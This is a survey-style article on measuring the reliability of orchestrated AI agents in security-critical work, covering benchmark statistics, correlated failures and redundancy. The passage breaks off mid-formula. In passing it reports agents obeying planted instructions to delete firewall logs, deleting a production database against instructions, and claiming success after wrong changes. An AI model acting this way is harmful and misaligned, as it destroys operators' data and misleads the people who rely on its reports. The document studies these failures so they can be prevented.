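# Reliability of orchestrated AI agents and their deployment in security-critical settings

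## Agents, orchestrators and security-critical settings

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can search a database, edit a file or restart a server on its own. Organisations increasingly give one job to several agents under an orchestrator, the program or model that divides a task among agents, passes information between them and combines their results. Many of these systems do research or programming, where someone can usually correct a mistake afterwards. Others have access to things an organisation has to protect, such as customer records or firewalls, and a failure can let an intruder in, destroy data or switch off a defence. The people responsible for these systems therefore need to know how often they fail and how much damage a failure can do.

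### The parts of an agent

An agent has a model, tools, memory and permissions. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and can produce both ordinary sentences and requests to other software, known as tool calls. A tool call might run a search, delete a file or make a payment. Memory holds a record of the work so far, and permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the tool calls can reach.

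*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The history *h* starts with the task description. At each step *t*, the language model serves as a decision function π that picks an action from the history: *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as a list of search results. The program then adds the action and observation to the history, *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and the loop repeats. If the history becomes longer than the model can take in, the program shortens it.

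Many agent failures follow from this loop. The model chooses each action from a history that includes everything its tools have returned, so one bad search result can affect every later action. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent treats them as its own orders. A long job can also push an early instruction out of the history.

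In the formal definition, an agent can take any action for which it has a tool and valid settings. These actions often include some that the user does not want. The authorization boundary is the set of limits a user has placed on what an agent may do, what it may act on, and whose approval it needs. An unauthorized action is any action outside that boundary, even if the software permits it. The rule of least privilege is meant to reduce the number of unauthorized actions an agent can take by giving each component only the access its current task needs.

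### From request to combined result

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrated system that the company's customers use. A user might ask for a list of companies that make AI agents. A lead agent, which is the orchestrator, plans an approach and saves the plan separately, because the program cuts the history once it passes 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at once. A subagent is an agent that receives part of a task from an orchestrator or another agent. Each one searches the web, evaluates the results and sends back its findings. The lead agent waits for all of them to finish, combines their findings and decides whether to create more subagents. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user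 receives the report with citations.

A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its information and limits, from one agent to another. Anthropic's engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of their lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This wasted some computing, but a vague boundary could have done much more harm if the subagents had been able to change or delete things.

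An orchestrator can be an agent itself, as in Anthropic's system, or an ordinary program with fixed rules. Either way, its designers must decide how much authority it has. Kim and colleagues list the choices: how to combine the subagents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

The pattern of who communicates with whom is the system's topology. Kim and colleagues compare four:

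- Independent workers tackle the task separately, and a final step merges their outputs.
- In a hierarchy, an orchestrator hands out the parts and collects the results, and the agents below it have no contact with one another.
- In a peer network, every agent exchanges messages with every other, and the group settles on an answer by discussion.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator in charge but also lets some agents message each other directly.

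One product can offer more than one of these. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic describes subagents that work alone and return their results to the main conversation, which is a hierarchy. The tool also has "agent teams", where a lead assigns the work and, as Anthropic explains, teammates communicate directly, which makes a hybrid. The choice affects how far a mistake travels, and Kim and colleagues measured large differences. Security officials also separate the cases. In NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a set of security controls still in development, the US standards institute plans one set for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

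### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for how systems fail long before AI agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites them or a check catches them.

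Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case where the distinction is useful. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed. In the older vocabulary, the outdated document in the store is the fault, presenting it as current is the error, and giving the technician the wrong advice is the failure. If the software had compared dates before showing the document, the fault would have stayed harmless.

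Avižienis and colleagues judge whether service is correct by the system's function, or what it is for, because the written specification can be wrong. This matters a great deal for agents, whose instructions are often a few ordinary sentences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require a reboot, so it follows its instruction but fails to provide correct service.

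### Reliability, capability and security

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability means little without evidence, a definition of failure and a statement of the operating conditions. These conditions are the tasks, inputs, tools and users that the claim covers. If the model or a tool changes, the old evidence may no longer apply.

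Capability is how well a system can do a task, usually measured by an average score. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. That figure measures capability, but it doesn't show whether the system would answer the same question equally well tomorrow.

Two agents can each complete 90% of their tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. If one fails on the same tenth every time, its owner can give those tasks to someone else. If the other fails on any task one time in ten, nobody can tell beforehand which tasks it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy is a poor guide to dependability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. Average accuracy also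 counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each.

The criteria for success differ too. Pan and colleagues treat an unauthorized action as a failure even if the final answer is right. In their account, an agent behaves reliably when it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion, stops and asks a person, though a capability test would usually mark the task as incomplete.

Security combines three properties: confidentiality (no unauthorized disclosure), integrity (no unauthorized alteration) and availability for authorized use. It overlaps with reliability, but it also has to hold against deliberate attack. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast ordinary programming, where things go wrong by bad luck ("Murphy's" computer), with the design of systems that a hostile opponent can manipulate at will. They describe a British bank that stored each customer's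 encrypted PIN on the card without linking it to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. Random damage to a card would hardly ever have produced another valid account number, but the thief could produce one whenever he liked, and he taught others how to do it. *Foreword by Bruce Schneier*, written for a textbook on security engineering, draws the same distinction between software that withstands random faults and software that withstands an intelligent adversary.

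A failure rate from ordinary test runs is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will fail under attack. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains wording that misleads an agent. The agent will rarely encounter that wording by chance, but an attacker who discovers it will send it every time.

Researchers differ on whether reliability should cover attacks. Rabanser and colleagues leave them out and study natural variation and incidental faults, while Pan and colleagues count attacks among the operating conditions. An advantage of the narrow definition is that repeated trials can produce a meaningful failure rate. The broad definition is closer to what operators face, since they can't keep all malicious users away from a system on the internet. A reliability claim based on the narrow definition needs separate evidence about attacks before anyone uses it to justify a deployment.

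### How an accident and an attack do the same damage

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches on company devices. The organisation gives it broad write access to the file system for this. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the record of who came through the firewall.

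Now suppose an honest administrator asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent mistakes the logs for unneeded files. It makes the same tool call under the same permission and deletes the same files. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real accident of this type, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. The excessive write access is the vulnerability in both versions of the story, and removing it would prevent both. Training the model better or filtering suspicious requests might prevent only one.

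Such access can also pass from one agent to another. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for its coding agent Codex, a subagent inherits the restrictions of the session that created it. If the user loosened those restrictions during the session, the subagent inherits the looser ones, even if its own settings file has different defaults.

### What makes a setting security-critical

A setting is security-critical if a failure can expose, corrupt or disable something that needs protection. The severity of a failure depends first on the agent's exposure, meaning what it can reach. Agentic systems often hold company data and the keys to other services in one place, which makes them attractive targets, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

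Irreversibility matters because an organisation can restore a changed file from a backup but cannot take back a leaked secret. The agencies want a person to approve actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Such oversight is difficult because agents can act faster than people can follow, and a hundred servers may have the wrong setting before anyone checks the first. Where there are adversaries, they actively search for the rare input that makes the system fail.

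Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure's severity roughly by comparing its harm with the benefit the system normally provides. The two are about equal in a minor failure, while the harm is orders of magnitude larger in a catastrophic one. An agent that saves a technician an afternoon but could shut down a treatment plant clearly risks a catastrophic failure, even if it seldom fails.

### The water utility

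The example from here on is an invented water utility that uses five agents to patch its office servers. Some of those servers also connect to the control network, which runs the pumps and valves. The agents form a hierarchy, and an engineer must approve every installation. Three of the role names (orchestrator, reader and actuator) come from the agencies' guidance, which recommends separate roles with clear boundaries.

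| Role | Job | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Plans the work and hands each agent its part | Omits a vulnerable server; drops the restriction to office servers; asks for installation before testing ends |
| Reader | Collects notices of newly found vulnerabilities | Misses a notice; passes on a superseded one; obeys instructions that someone planted in a notice |
| Writer | Prepares the patch | Leaves the hole open; breaks a program the server needs; adds a change nobody requested |
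| Tester | Tries the patch on a copy of the server | Passes a bad patch; rejects a good one; tests a different version from the one awaiting installation |
| Engineer | Approves or refuses installation | Approves a harmful patch, perhaps because the summary left something out |
| Actuator | Installs the approved patch | Installs without approval or on the wrong server; reports success after an installation that did not work |

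The reader agent doesn't need permission to change anything, while the actuator needs administrator rights on the servers. The actuator's authorization boundary is narrower than those rights. It may install only the approved version, only on the listed office servers, and only after the engineer has agreed. If it installs a working patch before the engineer agrees, the system has failed even if every server keeps running.

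An agent can fail without the utility's whole system failing. If the reader passes on a superseded notice, the reader has failed, but for the system the notice is only an error, which the tester or the engineer may still catch. The system fails when a harmful or unauthorized change reaches a server, or when protected information leaks.

The utility's definition of failure also has to include a deadline for the patch. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask the engineer, but if uncertain patches then sit in a queue for three weeks, the servers stay vulnerable to anyone who has read the same public notice.

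## Measuring one agent's reliability

Suppose the water utility's tester agent gives the right verdict on a certain patch in 80% of attempts. If the utility runs the test five times and the attempts are independent, the probability that all five verdicts are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%. The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on whether the utility needs just one verdict to be right or all five.

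All-of-*k* success, also written pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best. It doesn't suit an agent that installs software or deletes files, because a later success may not undo the damage from an earlier failure.

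The average success rate over a set of tasks doesn't determine all-of-*k* success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has an all-of-five success of 33%. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 80%, but its all-of-five success is 80%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore calculate all-of-*k* success for each task before averaging. They also show that raising an observed success rate to the *k*th power gives too high an estimate on average. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, this method gives 33% for five attempts. The unbiased estimate is the share of possible groups of five runs that contain no failure, which is 4,368 out of 15,504, or 28%.

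### Repeated runs of recent models

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the databases ended in the right state, with no extra changes.

| Model | Average success | All-of-20 success |
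|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra completed 47% of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 18%. About four-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's successes came from tasks it never failed, compared with less than a third of Kimi-K3's. An operator could much more easily find tasks to entrust to GPT-6 Astra.

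In about 80% of the failed attempts, averaged across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, it made a change that left the records wrong. Some of those agents changed the wrong record and then reported success, which is worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

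Results on programming tests are similar. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. However, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its overall score was the most stable from run to run because changes on different tasks cancelled out.

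*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 tasks involving aircraft emergency procedures. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed within three runs. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, it often completed that step in another run of the same task, which suggests it was able to do the step but did not do it consistently. This was true of more than half the omissions for 10 of the 12 models.

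The gap is smaller on some tests. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% on a set of customer-service tasks, and 82% when success required passing all three runs. If the model had been equally likely to fail on every task, the second figure would have been 73%, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, 24 tasks passed at least once, but only 12 of them passed in all five runs.

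### Differences between kinds of work

An average can also combine tasks an agent does well with tasks it does badly. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% of attempts at car insurance tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates that agents used by its own staff completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of this breakdown for August to October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research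 infrastructure.

OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may have come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). The figures are also averages, so they don't give the chance that an agent would complete the same assignment five times in a row. Even so, the range from 25% to 79% is a good reason for the utility to measure its writer and reader separately rather than rely on one score for the model behind both.

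### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

An operator needs to know more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns, or dimensions. They defined twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
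| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in a similar order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives changes to data formats and tool settings |
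| | Prompts | How much survives a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

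The formula for outcome consistency over *T* tasks is *C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)², where *p*ₜ is the observed success rate on task *t*. A task with four successes in five runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does a task with one success in five. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to separate consistency from capability, but the score is therefore only useful alongside the success rate. Five runs also give a rough estimate. A task that an agent completes half the time has a true score of 0, but its score from five runs averages 0.2 because of chance variation.

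Calibration and discrimination are easy to mix up. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence after every task and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an engineer decide which results to check. An agent with good discrimination reports lower confidence on the tasks it got wrong, so the engineer can check the low-confidence results first.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. But an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that destroys a database in 1% of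 tasks. Operators of security-critical systems should therefore look at severe violations one by one.

### What improved and what barely did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent did every task five times. Where they could, they set the models' temperature to zero to reduce random variation in the output. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding differences in the hardware and changes in server load.

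They also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed data formats, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result.

The models became much more accurate over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

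Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench the gains were modest. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the answers an agent was most confident about, accuracy for most models was no better than if they had chosen answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Most agents in the airline tasks were also still severely overconfident. The utility therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will stop and ask the engineer when it should.

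Models handled faults and changed formats well, but many lost accuracy when someone reworded the instructions. The fault test may have been fairly gentle, because in the published pseudocode the software around each tool call retries a fault up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault persists with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so an agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail. Harsher conditions did more damage in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), where the success rate of the five best models dropped from 92.9% to 46.3% when their tasks included hazards.

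Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the Princeton study. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and a different one could change the results. They used an AI model to judge rule violations, and it can make mistakes. The set of airline tasks is small because earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

Running the same 26 tasks more times would not make up for having so few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate as (τ² + *q*/*N*)/*M*, for *M* tasks with *N* runs each. τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks, and *q*/*N* is the noise from the limited number of runs. Extra runs reduce only *q*/*N*. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gave 0.025, which makes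 the result look about three times as precise as it is.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that better models will make it unnecessary. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. Current models fall well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. When accuracy is imperfect, it doesn't determine how predictably an agent fails. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which have nearly equal averages, are a newer example.

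The objection still has some force, because in the tests with hazards, every model with repeated runs lost more from tasks it could no longer solve in any of four attempts than from tasks it solved only sometimes. Recovering the tasks it never solved would take greater capability, not just more consistent behaviour. Both capability and consistency need measuring, at least until agents score perfectly on the work their owners actually give them. Even then, an agent with a perfect score on a limited number of runs may occasionally fail.

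### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run. The chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To support a claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, its owner needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the owner needs about 47,000 runs in total.

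Small tests therefore cannot rule out a high failure rate. By the exact formula, five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 20 such runs with a rate of up to 14%. GPT-6 Astra could still fail one in ten attempts, on average, at a task it completed 20 times out of 20. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of statistical error falls to zero after a perfect record, even though such a record does not show that the true success rate is 100%.

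The 30,000 runs must all be of the same system. According to Pan and colleagues, even a change to a prompt or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. If the utility's supplier replaces the model after 20,000 clean runs, the count may have to start again. At 40 installations a month, the utility would need more than 60 years to collect 30,000 runs from ordinary work. It can run tests much faster on copies of its servers, but the copies may lack whatever makes a real server fail.

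The runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do. Thirty thousand repetitions of one patch show little about how the agent will handle a different one. The classical measure of reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think it is too early to apply this measure to agents in general. An agent on the open web can encounter almost any page or instruction, so testers have no fixed range of tasks to sample from. Pan and colleagues are more optimistic and consider the established methods a usable foundation. The utility is in a better position than most because it can list its servers and the kinds of patch it installs.

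Even a good sample can miss rare inputs. If misleading wording appears in one document in 100,000, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 30,000 documents has a 74% chance of missing it. Overlooked failures also weaken the evidence. If the program or person checking the results notices only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is much stricter than one in 10,000. The units differ, and most agent failures are not catastrophes, but the same arithmetic applies. Verifying the target through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

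Certification therefore can't depend on counting hours without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe a process that sorts possible failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets the strictest targets for the worst. It also requires flight-critical software to produce the same result every time it gets the same inputs. Agents built on language models don't meet that requirement, because their results vary even at temperature zero. The utility can still prevent some of the worst failures by design. If the actuator's account has no rights on the pump controllers, an engineer can check that it won't install anything on them by inspecting the access rules, instead of relying on 30,000 runs without a failure.

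## How errors combine across steps and agents

A patch at the water utility goes through five steps, from the orchestrator planning it to the actuator installing it. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, then out of 100 jobs, 98 get through the first step, about 96 through the second, and about 90 through all five.

Engineers call this a series system, because it works only if every part works. For steps with success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that all succeed is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. For the utility's job this is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Twenty such jobs contain 100 steps, and the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

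### What the series rule assumes

The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently and that nobody corrects a mistake along the way.

When failures cluster on the same jobs, more jobs finish without any failure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives limits on the chance that every step succeeds, however the failures are related. That chance is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates and at most the success rate of the least reliable step. For five steps that each succeed 98% of the time, it is between 90% and 98%, so multiplying the success rates gives a result close to the worst case. For 100 such steps, the limits are 0% and 98%, a range too wide to be of much use to the utility.

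Correcting errors at each step can greatly reduce failures. If a step fails with probability *q*, and a check corrects a share *c* of its errors, the remaining failure rate is *q*(1 − *c*). Correcting 80% of errors at every step therefore reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.4%. The chance that one job succeeds rises to 98%, and the chance that all twenty jobs succeed from 13% to 67%. However, if the same check also spoils 0.5% of correct results, the chance that all twenty succeed drops to 41%.

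### Redundancy and common causes

The utility could also add more checkers. Suppose three of them examine every patch, any one can block it, and each misses 10% of bad patches. If they err independently, a bad patch gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. However, if each checker also rejects 10% of good patches, together they block 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the good ones. A majority vote would block only 2.8% of good patches, but it would also let through 2.8% of bad ones (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

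The figure of one in a thousand no longer holds if the checkers share a weakness, such as running on the same model or reading the same outdated notice. A common-cause failure occurs when such a weakness makes several components fail together. Safety engineers often describe these failures with the beta-factor model, which *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) takes from an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

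The model splits each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that affects all the components at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of three checkers misses a bad patch with probability *q*, the chance that all three miss it is approximately:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³

With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3%, which is thirty times the figure for independent checkers. Adding seven more checkers would leave it at about 3%, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of checkers.

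| Share of misses with a common cause | All three checkers miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

If 1% of the misses have a common cause, the miss rate under the strict rule doubles. The miss rate under the majority vote changes less, mainly because it was much higher to begin with.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

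In software, the argument about common causes goes back to N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote, without contacting one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A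 few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

People who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory in 1985. Suppose three checkers review patches, and one bad patch in ten is hard to recognise. Each checker misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, which averages 10%. If the checkers err independently on each patch, all three miss 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or 1.7%, of the bad patches. This is 17 times the 0.1% obtained by cubing the average miss rate.

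Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had each of 23 models write the program in three languages, using tools from five suppliers, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different tools and languages did not prevent shared failures. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

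Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The remaining 419 failures seem to come from groups in which at least two programs shared a mistake. The experiment used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other software.

### Shared mistakes between language models

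Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Models used as judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

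The models in that comparison are old, so the exact rates may have changed, but more recent tests still find a lot of overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

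A vote with many possible answers goes wrong when enough voters err and their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both conditions in one measure. When testers can only approve or reject, their wrong verdicts on the same item always match, so the second condition gives no protection.

In programming tests, varying the model also helped more than varying the language or the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed a few basic tests. On average, 88% of those were fully correct, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if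 the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share dropped to 24%. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would often be most useful.

### Agents built on one model

A system of agents often uses the same model for every agent, with different instructions for the writer and the tester. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a model in 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran on the same small model, Mistral Small.

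In that group, the first agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

Pan and colleagues call this "correlation failure" and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. Whether multiplying overestimates or underestimates reliability depends on the design. The probability that both agents succeed is *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of their results, and the probability that both fail is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) plus the same covariance. Here the covariance was about 0.22. Both agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks, while multiplying their reliabilities gives 38%. Multiplying therefore underestimated the reliability of a series in which both must succeed, and greatly overestimated that of a design in which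 the second agent is a backup for the first.

When one agent hands work to another, the second may fail because the work it received was bad. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that never saw each other's output, and pairs using the same model still failed together on more than 80% of the tasks where at least one failed. Replacing one agent with a different model clearly weakened the link between their failures. A replacement from a different company made no clear further difference, though they tested only one replacement from the same company and one from a different company.

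The high failure rates and small models limit how far these numbers apply to current systems. A follow-up partly addressed this by using a stronger model, Grok 4.5, for the first agent. That agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent, still on Mistral Small, failed on all 33 as well. If the agents had failed independently, both would have failed on only about two tasks. Because the first agent handed its work to the second, its errors may have caused some of the joint failures.

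### The case for consensus

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue that enough redundancy can reduce errors to 3.4 per million actions, a manufacturing target known as Six Sigma. Their concern is the series rule, under which an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 37% of 100-step jobs. Their system splits a job into small actions, has five agents attempt each one, and accepts the majority answer. If no answer gets at least 60% of the votes, the system adds more agents, up to 13.

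For an odd number *n* of agents, each wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a majority is wrong is:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

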